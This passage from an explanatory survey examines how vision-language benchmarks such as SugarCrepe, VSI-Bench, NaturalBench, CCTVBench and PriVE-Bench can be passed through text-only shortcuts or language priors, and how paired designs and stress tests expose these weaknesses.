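log P(*C*) = log P(*c*₁) + log P(*c*₂ | *c*₁) + … + log P(*c*ₙ | *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ₋₁)

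and the average log-likelihood is log P(*C*) ÷ *n*. The two can favour different captions. Suppose a true caption has 9 tokens and a total of −18, or −2.00 per token. The hard negative adds "and a squirrel", three tokens that contribute −5.5 between them, and leaves the rest unchanged. Its total is −23.5, so the total favours the true caption. But its average is −1.96, so the average favours the hard negative.

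Udandarao and colleagues also trained captioning models on web data, fine-tuned some of them on COCO, and tested them without images, using average log-likelihood. The last column shows the best of these. The CLIP model in the comparison is a small one from OpenAI.

| SugarCrepe items | Number | CLIP | LLaMA-2, total | LLaMA-2, average | Captioner without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object added | 2,062 | 77.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% | 97.8% |
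| Attribute added | 692 | 68.2% | 93.6% | 51.6% | 99.3% |
| Object replaced | 1,652 | 90.9% | 46.3% | 43.2% | 71.6% |
| Attribute replaced | 788 | 80.0% | 59.0% | 55.3% | 74.0% |
| Relation replaced | 1,406 | 69.2% | 67.4% | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Objects swapped | 246 | 61.4% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 74.4% |
| Attributes swapped | 666 | 64.0% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 78.4% |
| Mean of the seven types | | 72.9% | 70.9% | 52.5% | 82.4% |

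The captioner scored 9.5 points higher than CLIP without access to any test images. Its mean is also slightly above that of the best of Hsieh and colleagues' 17 CLIP models, which works out to 81.9%.

Much of its lead comes from the items with an added object or attribute. Without them, its mean is 76.0% to CLIP's 73.1%, and CLIP is well ahead on replaced objects. In the added items, the hard negative is nearly always longer, so a rule that picks the shorter caption should get almost all of them right. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. For added attributes, Hsieh and colleagues asked ChatGPT for something "plausible but uncommon", and a model trained on captions would give uncommon attributes a low probability.

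Another cue is the style of COCO's annotators, who wrote the true captions. Fine-tuning a captioner on COCO's texts alone raised its accuracy on replaced objects from 58.2% to 71.1%. In a related test from *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026), a program compared both captions with what people had written about a different, randomly chosen photograph, and the more similar caption was the true one 63.1% of the time.

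### Why passing one text-only check proves little

*Whispers from the Neighbors* nevertheless treats SugarCrepe as the exception among these benchmarks. GPT-2 solved 97% to 98% of ARO's order items but only 44.4% of SugarCrepe's items, which is below chance. The apparent contradiction with Udandarao and colleagues probably comes from a difference in scoring. With average log-likelihood scoring, LLaMA-2's overall accuracy is 44.9% when weighted by the number of items in each type, almost the same as GPT-2's.

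That overall figure combines 72% on swapped attributes with 16% on added objects. Scoring 16% on a two-caption choice is strong evidence of an artifact, because picking the opposite caption each time would score 84%. A benchmark can therefore contain cues that a trained model could learn to use even when the text-only score is near or below 50%.

The results for Flan-T5, another language model, differ in the same way. Lin and colleagues, who averaged over tokens, measured 41% on the items with additions, while Udandarao and colleagues measured 97.2% on added objects and 79.5% across the seven types.

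They also tested the grammar scorer that Hsieh and colleagues had used for refinement. It averaged 52.7%, about what the procedure guarantees. Two closely related models, trained on other language tasks, averaged 67.8% and 68.5%, so balancing the benchmark against one scorer had not balanced it even against similar models.

Udandarao and colleagues trace these problems to a difference in origin, since people usually wrote the true captions and programs or language models the false ones. They make four recommendations:

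- Take the true and false captions from the same source, either all from people or all from the same generator.
- Use several true and several false captions for each image.
- Require a model to match several captions and several images at once.
- Don't rely on a single model to filter out easy items.

The second recommendation is weak by itself, because ARO's order items already have four false captions each and language models solve nearly all of them. The third is stronger. A text-only model gives the same caption the higher score whichever image comes with it, so if each caption is true of only one image, the model must get one image wrong. The same reasoning applies to two images and two questions. The first recommendation also has a limit, since captions from the same source can still differ in length or plausibility.

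### A stress test for question answering

Templates for questions can leave patterns just as rules for captions do. The usual check is to have a model answer the questions without the images, but this finds only what the model can already do. Brown and colleagues propose that a benchmark's makers also measure what a text-only model could learn from the benchmark itself, before they release it. Their test-set stress test works like this:

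1. Divide the benchmark's questions at random into five equal parts.
2. Train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, answer options and correct answers of four parts.
3. Score the model on the fifth part, which it has not trained on.
4. Start again from the original model for each of the other parts, until every question has a score.
5. Average the scores and subtract what the same model scored before any training.

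For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. For numerical questions, answers close to the correct one get partial credit. The procedure takes 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other parts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and objects in videos) | 24.7% | 42.7% | 17.9 |
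| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth) | 47.3% | 60.3% | 13.1 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2% | 33.4% | 4.1 |
| MMMU (specialist knowledge) | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |
| MMStar (selected to require images) | 24.2% | 29.5% | 5.4 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which both use question templates, show much larger gains than the other benchmarks. MMStar is a useful control because its makers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the images. Before training, the text-only model scored almost the same on MMStar (24.2%) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%). Training then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench, a difference that the usual check without training would have missed.

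Several questions in VSI-Bench can be about the same scene, so the model might have learned facts about particular rooms. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with all the questions about a scene in the same part, and the gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The size of the gain on CV-Bench is less certain. It varied between about 13 and 18 points when they reran the test, and it depends on how they score the untrained model's answers that don't name an option.

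### Learnable patterns and prior knowledge

The subtraction in the last step is meant to separate statistical shortcuts, which a model can learn from the benchmark, from knowledge-based ones. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, while a bookcase is closer in none of 42. A model could learn this pattern only from the benchmark's answers. GPT-4o's success on MMMU without the images probably comes mostly from prior knowledge.

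VSI-Bench includes questions about the length of an object's longest side, and its dishwashers average 90.4 cm, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. A model could learn this typical length from other questions in the benchmark or know it already. The stress test counts this knowledge as a learnable pattern only to the extent that training improves the answer. Training may also teach the model the answer format or help it use what it already knew, so the gain is an imperfect measure of patterns specific to the benchmark.

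A model can do well on a medical benchmark by learning patterns from text alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the training questions of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out test questions, the model outscored every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

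Asadi and colleagues also found that the result of a text-only check depends on the instructions. GPT-5.1 usually did better when they left out the image without saying so than when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. A check that asks for guesses may therefore miss questions that the model can answer from the text.

### Removing the questions that text-only models can answer

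The stress test also gives every question its own score, so a benchmark's makers can remove the easiest ones. Brown and colleagues remove questions in batches and rescore the rest after each batch, because removing questions can create new patterns. For example, removing most of the counting questions with the answer "2" makes another number the best guess.

Removing questions that a text-only model gets right will lower text-only scores almost by definition. Brown and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between a model's scores with and without the video after this removal, and compared it with the gap after removing the same number of questions at random. They used a model they had fine-tuned on questions from VSI-Bench's templates.

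| VSI-Bench questions removed | Share removed | Gap in points | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 | |
| Automatically, in two broad groups | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Automatically, within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| By hand-written filters for each type | 54% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The hand-written filters worked best. They lowered the model's score without the video from 44.7% to 32.0%, while its score with the video fell less, from 57.1% to 48.7%. But they changed what the benchmark covers by removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones. On MMMU, removing 100 questions widened the gap between another model's scores with and without visual input from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 that random removal produced.

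Without such a comparison, filtering can exaggerate the problem. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 77% of MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscopy questions with up to five options. But if three models guessed independently among five options, the same filter would remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of a benchmark with no shortcuts.

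The filter also keeps only questions that all three models got wrong without the images. This may help explain why GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance for five options. Asadi and colleagues present the filtered scores only as a comparison among the models used for filtering.

In Brown and colleagues' method, too, the choice of questions to remove depends on the filtering model. They also built a simpler scorer from statistics such as the average size of each kind of object. Together, this scorer and the language model removed 1,132 questions, but only 68 were on both lists. Neither scorer receives the image, so neither can detect a visual cue such as a background that often goes with one answer.

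## NaturalBench: two images and two questions in each test

Testing several images and texts together, as Udandarao and colleagues recommend, can prevent a text-only model from passing. *NaturalBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle by using two photographs and two questions in each test. The researchers searched existing collections for pairs of photographs that models already confuse and left them unedited, so a model has no filled patches or other traces of editing to detect.

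This invented test has the same answer pattern as NaturalBench's real tests. Photograph A shows a man standing behind a seated woman, and photograph B shows a woman standing behind a seated man.

| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the man standing behind the woman? | yes | no |
| Is the woman standing behind the man? | no | yes |

A model that ignores the images gives the same answer across each row, so it gets exactly one answer right per row. A model that ignores the questions gives the same answer down each column, so it gets exactly one right per column. Both score 50% on individual answers, and neither can get all four right. In the multiple-choice tests, options A and B replace "yes" and "no".

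### Finding the pairs and writing the questions

Goyal and colleagues had paid workers pick the second image for each question in VQA v2. Li and colleagues left the search to models like CLIP, which give a matching score *S*(*i*, *t*) to an image *i* and a caption *t*. For the photographs in Flickr30k, they worked as follows:

1. A program takes two photographs with their captions, (*i*₀, *t*₀) and (*i*₁, *t*₁). A model matches them correctly if *S*(*i*₀, *t*₀) and *S*(*i*₁, *t*₁) are both higher than *S*(*i*₀, *t*₁) and *S*(*i*₁, *t*₀). The program looks for pairs where at least one of these comparisons goes wrong, and keeps those that both a version of CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, get wrong. This gave about 2,000 pairs.
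2. People removed about 800 pairs in which one caption was true of both photographs.
3. GPT-4 received the two captions, without the photographs, and wrote two questions. The first had to be true of caption 1 and false of caption 2, and the second the reverse.
4. Two annotators answered each question for each photograph, with "unanswerable" as a third option. An item stayed only if both agreed on the correct answer. Otherwise, GPT-4 tried again, up to three times.

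The last step is needed because captions, like scene graphs, leave things out. For example, GPT-4 wrote "Is the motorcyclist wearing a red and white uniform?" for a pair of photographs, but the answer was "yes" for both.

With a second collection, DOCCI, this produced 7,600 English items, which form 1,900 tests. Li and colleagues also made 2,400 items in Chinese and Hindi. Annotators spent around 500 hours on the work, or three to four minutes per item. That is longer than Gardner and colleagues' annotators needed to edit an NLVR2 item, but it includes the time spent checking, and the work does not require experts.

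The pairing prevented text-only models from doing well by using the questions alone. GPT-3.5 scored no better than chance, even after fine-tuning on half of the benchmark without the photographs.

### Four ways to count

Li and colleagues report four scores:

- **Accuracy** is the share of single answers that are correct. Guessing gives 50%.
- **Question accuracy** is the share of questions that a model answers correctly for both photographs. Guessing gives 0.5², or 25%.
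- **Image accuracy** is the share of photographs for which it answers both questions correctly. Guessing again gives 25%.
- **Group accuracy** is the share of tests in which all four answers are correct. Guessing gives 0.5⁴, or 6.3%.

Group accuracy is the same as contrast consistency for sets of four items.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, July 2026) reports group accuracies for five open models from before 2026. With the question placed after the image, InternVL3-8B scored 35.5%, Qwen3-VL-8B 35.1%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 27.7%, Gemma-3-27B 22.6% and LLaVA-1.5-7B 12.3%.

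These scores depend heavily on the prompt. When the question came before the image, Qwen2.5-VL's group accuracy fell by 17.5 points. In that order, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to every question, so its group accuracy was zero. The photographs and the words were the same in both orders, so these losses are not failures to recognise what is in a picture.

Abhinandan and colleagues traced the effect in Qwen3-VL by blocking the final prompt position, where the model produces its answer, from attending directly to the question. This lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last but made almost no difference when it came first, so in that order the model evidently made little direct use of the question. Giving the model the image and question twice raised its group accuracy to 37.4%, the best result for any of the five.

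Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, tested eleven open models, also from before 2026. The models got 64% to 80% of single answers right, but only 37% to 63% of pairs of linked answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat Qwen3-VL-8B on single answers, by 78.7% to 76.0%, whereas Abhinandan and colleagues found Qwen2.5-VL-7B well behind on group accuracy. A small lead on NaturalBench may therefore reflect the evaluation set-up more than the model.

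The closed models in the 2025 revision of *NaturalBench* scored higher. The last column of the table is calculated from the others, as the next part explains.

| | Accuracy | By question | By image | By group | Same answer for both photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% | about 5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 47.3% | 31% |
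| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9% | 61.3% | 64.0% | 36.9% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 14.8% | 59% |
| BLIP-2, smaller version | 56.2% | 14.0% | 17.1% | 2.1% | 84% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.3% | 50% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the 37-point gap between o3 and people shows where models stood in 2025. If o3's errors were independent, its 86.1% accuracy would give a group accuracy of 0.861⁴, or 55.0%, which is almost exactly what it scored. LLaVA-1.5-13B had a group accuracy of 14.8%, lower than the 22.5% that independent errors would give. BLIP-2's 2.1% is well below chance, which is possible only if something makes its answers systematically alike.

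### The same answer for both photographs

Almost every model had lower question accuracy than image accuracy. Li and colleagues write that every model did, but their table has one exception, a version of InstructBLIP. They attribute the difference mainly to models giving the same answer to a question for both images.

For the GQA templates, the published accuracies gave only upper and lower limits on how often a model repeated its answer. Li and colleagues also report question accuracy, so their scores give the share itself. If *a* is the accuracy and *b* the question accuracy, the share of questions with the same answer for both photographs is

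*s* = 2(*a* − *b*)

For GPT-4o, *s* is 2 × (81.6 − 64.4), or 34.4%. It got both answers right for 64.4% of questions, so it got both wrong for only 1.2%. When GPT-4o gave different answers for the two photographs, both were right about 98% of the time. The figure is about the same for o3 and 96% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. When the models failed to get both answers right, they had nearly always given the same answer for both photographs. The calculation again assumes that a model gives only the two possible answers.

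A model that repeats its answer for both photographs might have answered from a language prior without using them, or it might have detected a difference too small to change its answer. The final answers are the same in both cases, but the probabilities the model assigns to them differ.

### Moving the threshold

Li and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that a model gives to the two possible answers. For a question *q* and image *i*, the margin is

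*m*(*q*, *i*) = P(yes | *q*, *i*) − P(no | *q*, *i*)

The answer counts as "yes" if the margin is above a threshold τ, which is normally 0. Suppose that for "Is the man standing behind the woman?" the margin is 0.6 for photograph A and 0.2 for photograph B. Both are above 0, so the model answers "yes" twice and gets B wrong. With a threshold of 0.4, it would answer "yes" for A and "no" for B, both correctly.

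They then chose a new threshold for each test so that the answers had to differ. For question accuracy, this means checking which photograph has the larger margin. For group accuracy, a single threshold has to divide the four margins into two yeses and two noes.

This gives the model information it would not normally have, which also raises the score expected from guessing. If the answers to a question must differ between the two photographs, there are only two ways to assign them, so chance by question rises from 25% to 50%. If two of the four answers in a group must be yes, there are six possible arrangements, so chance by group rises from 6.3% to 16.7%.

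| | Chance, normal → adjusted | GPT-4o, normal → adjusted | LLaVA-1.5-13B, normal → adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| By question | 25% → 50% | 65.0% → 94.0% | 38.6% → 86.2% |
| By image | 25% → 50% | 67.0% → 90.5% | 43.5% → 78.6% |
| By group | 6.3% → 16.7% | 40.5% → 75.6% | 14.4% → 49.7% |

GPT-4o's normal scores differ slightly from those in the earlier table because they come from its probabilities instead of its written answers.

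The hint alone accounts for about 17 of the 29 points that GPT-4o gained in question accuracy. Questions it already had right for both photographs stay right, since their margins are already in the correct order. For the 34% or so where it repeated its answer, tossing a coin to decide which photograph gets the "yes" would be right half the time, which would raise question accuracy from 65% to about 82%. GPT-4o reached 94%, and the other 12 points come from information in its own probabilities. Among the questions where it repeated its answer, the correct photograph had the larger margin about 85% of the time.

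There is a similar limit on how much guessing could raise group accuracy. A guesser does best on a test with three correct answers. If the model has answered "yes" three times, for example, it has to change one of those answers, and a random choice is right a third of the time. Even if all of GPT-4o's failed tests were of this kind, guessing with the hint would raise its group accuracy only from 40.5% to about 60%. At least 15 of the 35 points gained must therefore come from information the model had extracted from the photographs and questions.

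This is good evidence that GPT-4o was not simply ignoring the photographs when it repeated an answer. A text-only model would have equal margins for both photographs, so its adjusted group accuracy would still be zero unless it broke ties by luck. But the adjustment depends only on which margin is larger, even if the two are 0.61 and 0.60, so a high adjusted score does not show that the model was close to changing its answer. Users also cannot apply the adjustment in practice, because a person who asks about one photograph has no second one to compare it with.

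Li and colleagues describe the bias as a preference for certain answers, such as "yes" and option "B". If GPT-4o's bias towards "yes" had been equally strong on every question, one threshold for the whole benchmark would have corrected it. The best such threshold raised its group accuracy only from 40.5% to 40.7%. Biases towards "yes" and "B" might partly cancel out in this calculation, but about three-quarters of the items are yes/no questions, so it seems more likely that the right threshold varies from question to question.

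The language prior does not seem to explain GPT-4o's result either. When Li and colleagues divided each answer's probability by its probability without the photograph, GPT-4o's group accuracy fell to 37.6%. The same correction helped some other models, raising the group accuracy of one version of LLaVA-OneVision from 28.6% to 33.2%.

Some of the variation may come from vague words, such as "extremely surprised" in a NaturalBench question about a woman's expression. A model could correctly judge which of two faces looks more surprised and still count both as "extremely surprised". Training can evidently correct part of the problem, whatever its cause. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on half of the tests raised its group accuracy on the other half by about 10 points, far more than the single threshold did.

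### How the choice of pairs affects the score

Li and colleagues chose pairs of photographs that particular models had confused. To see how much this selection mattered, they also had GPT-4 write questions for random pairs of photographs from Flickr30k.

| Group accuracy | Confusing pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 72.5% |
| InternLM-XC2-7B | 29.0% | 84.5% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.2-Plus | 27.8% | 83.0% |
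| Phi-3-Vision | 16.0% | 75.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral-7B) | 15.9% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 15.2% | 80.7% |
| BLIP-3 | 15.2% | 69.0% |

The choice of pairs changed the scores by 34 to 70 points. It also changed the ranking. GPT-4o was the best of the seven models on confusing pairs but second to last on random ones. Li and colleagues do not explain the reversal, though faulty questions among the random pairs could have contributed to it.

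The confusing pairs are useful for finding a weakness and comparing models on it, but neither column estimates how often a model relies on a shortcut in ordinary use. GPT-4o's group accuracy of 38.3% does not mean that it fails on 62% of the photographs people send it, because most photographs do not come from a collection of very similar pairs. The random pairs are no more representative, because their two photographs usually have little in common.

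Even when NaturalBench is used to compare models, the selection may favour some over others. Li and colleagues say that it does not target any particular question-answering model, but many open models of the time used a version of CLIP to process images. If CLIP represents two photographs in nearly the same way, a model built on it may have trouble telling them apart.

The confusing pairs from Flickr30k show that such errors carry over at least from one CLIP model to another. Li and colleagues used these pairs as a caption-matching test, in which guessing would pass 16.7% of them. They left out the CLIP model that helped select the pairs because it would have passed none. Of 17 other CLIP models, six scored below chance and the best passed 26.2%. The best version of SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind, passed 42.1%.

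The evidence for question-answering models is weaker. Molmo-72B and Qwen2-VL-72B share a language model, but only Molmo uses CLIP for images. Molmo's group accuracy was 29.3% and Qwen2-VL's was 36.9%. Their training also differs, which could explain the gap too.

Selection also affects the human score. An item entered the benchmark only if two annotators agreed on its answer, which removed many items that people find hard or ambiguous. Three other people then took the test and had a group score of 92.1%. Li and colleagues thus selected photographs that are difficult for models and questions that are easy for people, and both choices widen the gap between human and model scores.

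Another drawback of unedited photographs is that two similar ones still differ in many details, any of which may reveal the answer. For example, one question is "Is the dog chasing after a toy outdoors?" If the photograph for which the answer is "no" shows a dog indoors, a model can answer correctly for both photographs by looking for grass, without finding the toy. An edited contrast set could remove the toy and leave the grass. NaturalBench's design rules out shortcuts that use only the question or only the image, but a model can still pair the question with the wrong part of the image.

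### The same design with traffic videos

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) combine the four-way test with edited material in *CCTVBench*. They took 305 videos of real traffic accidents and used a video generator to produce a version of each without the accident. GPT-5 then wrote pairs of questions that could not both be answered "yes", such as questions giving two different accounts of a collision. The correct answers are one "yes" and one "no" for the real video, and "no" to both questions for the generated video.

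Three of the four correct answers in every test are "no", so a model that always answers "no" gets 75% of single answers right. Zhou and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "yes" items and "no" items. Such a model scores 50% on this measure. GPT-5 mini had the best balanced accuracy of the 14 models tested, at 70.4%, but got all four answers right in only 25.9% of tests. It answered both questions correctly for the real video in 56.6% of tests, but in more than half of those it got at least one answer wrong for the generated video.

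The uneven answers also raise the score a model can get by guessing. A model that answers "yes" at random a quarter of the time passes 0.25 × 0.75³, or 10.5%, of the tests, compared with 6.3% for one that answers "yes" half the time. Eight of the ten open models scored below 10.5%.

Generated videos bring back the risk of artifacts. Both answers for a generated video are always "no", so a model that could recognise one would get half of each test right without understanding the traffic. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on general-purpose video features to tell generated videos from real ones, and it was right 53.6% of the time. This rules out artifacts obvious enough for this classifier to detect, but a model trained on the videos themselves might still find others.

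## Edited images that contradict what models expect

Both photographs in a NaturalBench pair show ordinary scenes, so general knowledge rarely favours one answer. Other tests use images that conflict with general knowledge, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. An answer of three probably comes from prior knowledge of the logo, whereas an answer of six is some other mistake. Tests that erase an object seldom separate these two kinds of error, because most scenes look normal with or without the object.

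Researchers can then report three rates, which add up to 100%:

- accuracy, the share of answers that match the image
- the prior-following error rate, the share that match general knowledge and contradict the image
- the rate of other answers, which match neither or commit to nothing

### Three-legged birds and four-striped logos

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed a well-known feature in images of familiar things and asked models about it. They call the rate of errors that follow the model's prior the "bias rate". The table gives average results for five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

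| Domain | Change | Accuracy | Expected but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added to 23 birds and 68 mammals | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | Stripes, rings or similar features altered for two shoe brands and three car brands | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced in the starting position | 26.3% | 67.9% |
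| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | Lines or circles altered so that the textbook answer is wrong | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | Marks altered in one cell of a regular pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Mean | | 17.05% | 75.7% |

o4-mini listed 100 well-known animal species. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated a side view of each and then added a leg, and people kept one clear image for each of 91 species. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o produced the logos, which appear on realistic cars and shoes. Ordinary code drew the images for the other five domains. The benchmark has 1,392 images, including three sizes of each picture.

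All five models correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered images. On the altered images, o4-mini scored highest, at 20.25%, and GPT-4.1 lowest, at 13.88%. About nine in ten wrong answers were those expected for an unaltered image. The models did little better on direct yes-or-no questions, such as whether a five-legged puma was "an animal with 4 legs", and got about three-quarters of them wrong.

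The figures for illusions can't be compared directly with the rest because the questions are yes/no and half of the images are the original illusions, for which the textbook answer is right. The models scored 78.0% on the originals and 23.7% on the altered versions. A model that always gave the textbook answer would score 100% and 0%, so an average near 50% does not mean that the models were guessing. The 49.1% in the last column also appears to include errors on the original illusions, where a wrong answer contradicts the textbook one. Without the illusions, mean accuracy is 11.4%.

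Vo and colleagues invented the patterns in the grids, so the grids do not involve general knowledge. The expectation comes from the neighbouring cells, and 56% of the wrong answers matched that expectation.

### Removing the background and reasoning for longer

Vo and colleagues then removed the backgrounds. A program cut the objects out of the photographs, and code removed or substantially changed the surroundings in the drawn images. The last column is calculated from the other two.

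| | Correct | Expected but wrong | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the background | 17.1% | 75.7% | 7.3% |
| Without the background | 38.1% | 35.1% | 26.7% |

Accuracy rose by 21.09 points while the share of expected answers fell by about 41 points, so correct answers replaced only about half of the expected answers that disappeared. The surroundings evidently prompted many of the expected answers, but the models often miscounted even without those surroundings. "Background" is also a loose term here, because what surrounds the altered detail often identifies the subject.

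Vo and colleagues grouped the answers of Grok-4, o3 and o4-mini by how much reasoning the models had generated. For 36.1% of the questions, o3 generated none. As reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell, while the models gave the expected answer less and less often. Vo and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to "overthinking", but it could also occur if the models generate the most reasoning for the questions that are hardest for them. Testing the same questions with different limits on reasoning would separate the two explanations.

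In a separate test, o4-mini could run code to crop and enlarge the images. It did so for only 30% of the questions but answered 52% of those correctly, compared with 25% of all questions. Since the model chose when to use the tools, it may have used them on easier questions.

### Checks on the images

Low accuracy could also mean that the altered details were too small or unclear. Image size made little difference, with mean accuracy of 15.4% for the smallest versions and 18.3% for the largest. Models also did no better on images from their own family's generator. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected but wrong answer for every animal that Gemini 2.0 Flash had drawn. o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each scored almost the same across five repeated runs.

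The best check of whether people can see the edits is a test in which 78 participants viewed pictures of animals for a fixed time. Their accuracy on the altered animals was 50% after 0.2 seconds and 94% after 2 seconds. The extra legs are therefore clear to people, but Vo and colleagues did not repeat the test for the other six domains.

Some small models could count the legs too. Moondream-2B, which can mark the location of each object it counts, scored 74% on the animals but only 2% on the game boards and 0% on the patterned grids.

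Vo and colleagues later tested two newer models. Grok-4 scored 17.7% overall and GPT-5 scored 30.7%. Most of GPT-5's lead came from the chess pieces, on which it scored 84.7%, but it scored only 4.8% on the animals.

### PriVE-Bench

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test beyond counting. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, contains 1,469 edited items based on 722 original images. The edits remove an expected part of an object, change how many of a part it has (such as a bird's wings), alter a fashion brand's pattern, or change a feature of a common object, such as a basketball's colour. In the medical items, a program copies the tumour region from one type of brain scan into another type of scan of the same brain, and the model has to detect that the region does not match its surroundings.

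| | Original images, accuracy | Edited images, accuracy | Prior-following errors | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | 66.2% | 2.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% | 2.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% | 3.8% |
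| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | 53.9% | 6.4% |

These averages combine domains with very different results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 15.1% on counting but rose from 72.6% to 85.1% on common objects. The original images were evidently harder in some domains than in others.

Sun and colleagues interpret the low rates of answers that were neither correct nor expected as a sign that the models were following expectations and not just confused. But the question formats partly explain these rates. A wrong answer to a yes/no question is nearly always the expected one, and the multiple-choice questions ask models to choose between the correct answer and the expected one. Only the open-ended questions leave much room for a third answer. GPT-5's score of 15.1% on counting is stronger evidence, because a model that guessed between the correct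 and the expected answer would score about 50%.

The prompts matter even more for interpreting these results. In the main experiments, they include a reminder of the usual expectation before the question about the image. The reminder points to the right answer for an original image and the wrong answer for an edited one, so it can widen the gap by raising scores on the originals and lowering them on the edited images. Sun and colleagues also turned off extended reasoning where they could. They call the benchmark a stress test, and because the main results include no neutral version for comparison, the scores do not show how often GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 would overlook the same edits when asked a neutral question. But GPT-5's low score on the animals came from neutral questions, so models can fail without such a reminder.

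### Paired images, crops and zooms

Sun and colleagues also showed each model the original and edited images together and asked it to compare them. Accuracy rose for seven of the eight models, by 7.8 points for GPT-5 but 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, and fell by 8 points for the eighth, Gemma-3-12B. Averaged across the models, accuracy rose by 8 to 13 points in four domains but fell by 17 points on questions about missing parts. Seeing the complete object may have strengthened the models' expectation that the part would be there.

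In another experiment, the models received an enlarged view of the altered region, either as a crop or as an inset beside the full image.

| Change in accuracy, in points | Crop | Full image with enlarged inset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Average of the six open models | −3.6 | −3.0 |

The enlarged views helped the two closed models but slightly hurt the open ones on average. They worked best for common objects and medical scans and did not help with counting. Sun and colleagues chose the regions knowing where the edit was, so a model that had to find the region itself would probably gain less.

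Removing backgrounds helped the models Vo and colleagues tested much more than cropping helped those tested on PriVE-Bench. The reminder in PriVE-Bench's prompts may explain part of the difference, because it still suggests the expected answer after cropping has removed the visual cues for it.

### How much the question matters

Vo and colleagues tested how changes in wording and labelling affected accuracy on the same images. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered mean accuracy from 17.1% to 12.6%. Telling models to answer only from what was visible raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7.

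Replacing questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" with instructions such as "Count the legs of this animal" changed accuracy by only 1.2 points for the five main models. For two versions of Molmo, which can point at objects before counting them, it raised accuracy from 29.5% to 45.3%. The instructions made them point in 63% of cases, up from 39%. A small change in wording can therefore have a large effect on accuracy if it changes how a model approaches the task.

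In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) left 540 ordinary images unchanged and altered the questions more radically. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image, basing three on the original question or on simpler questions about what the image shows, and the fourth on the image alone. The table compares accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on the fourth kind.

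| | Original question | Question written from the image alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.8% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58.9% | 27.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 10.0% |
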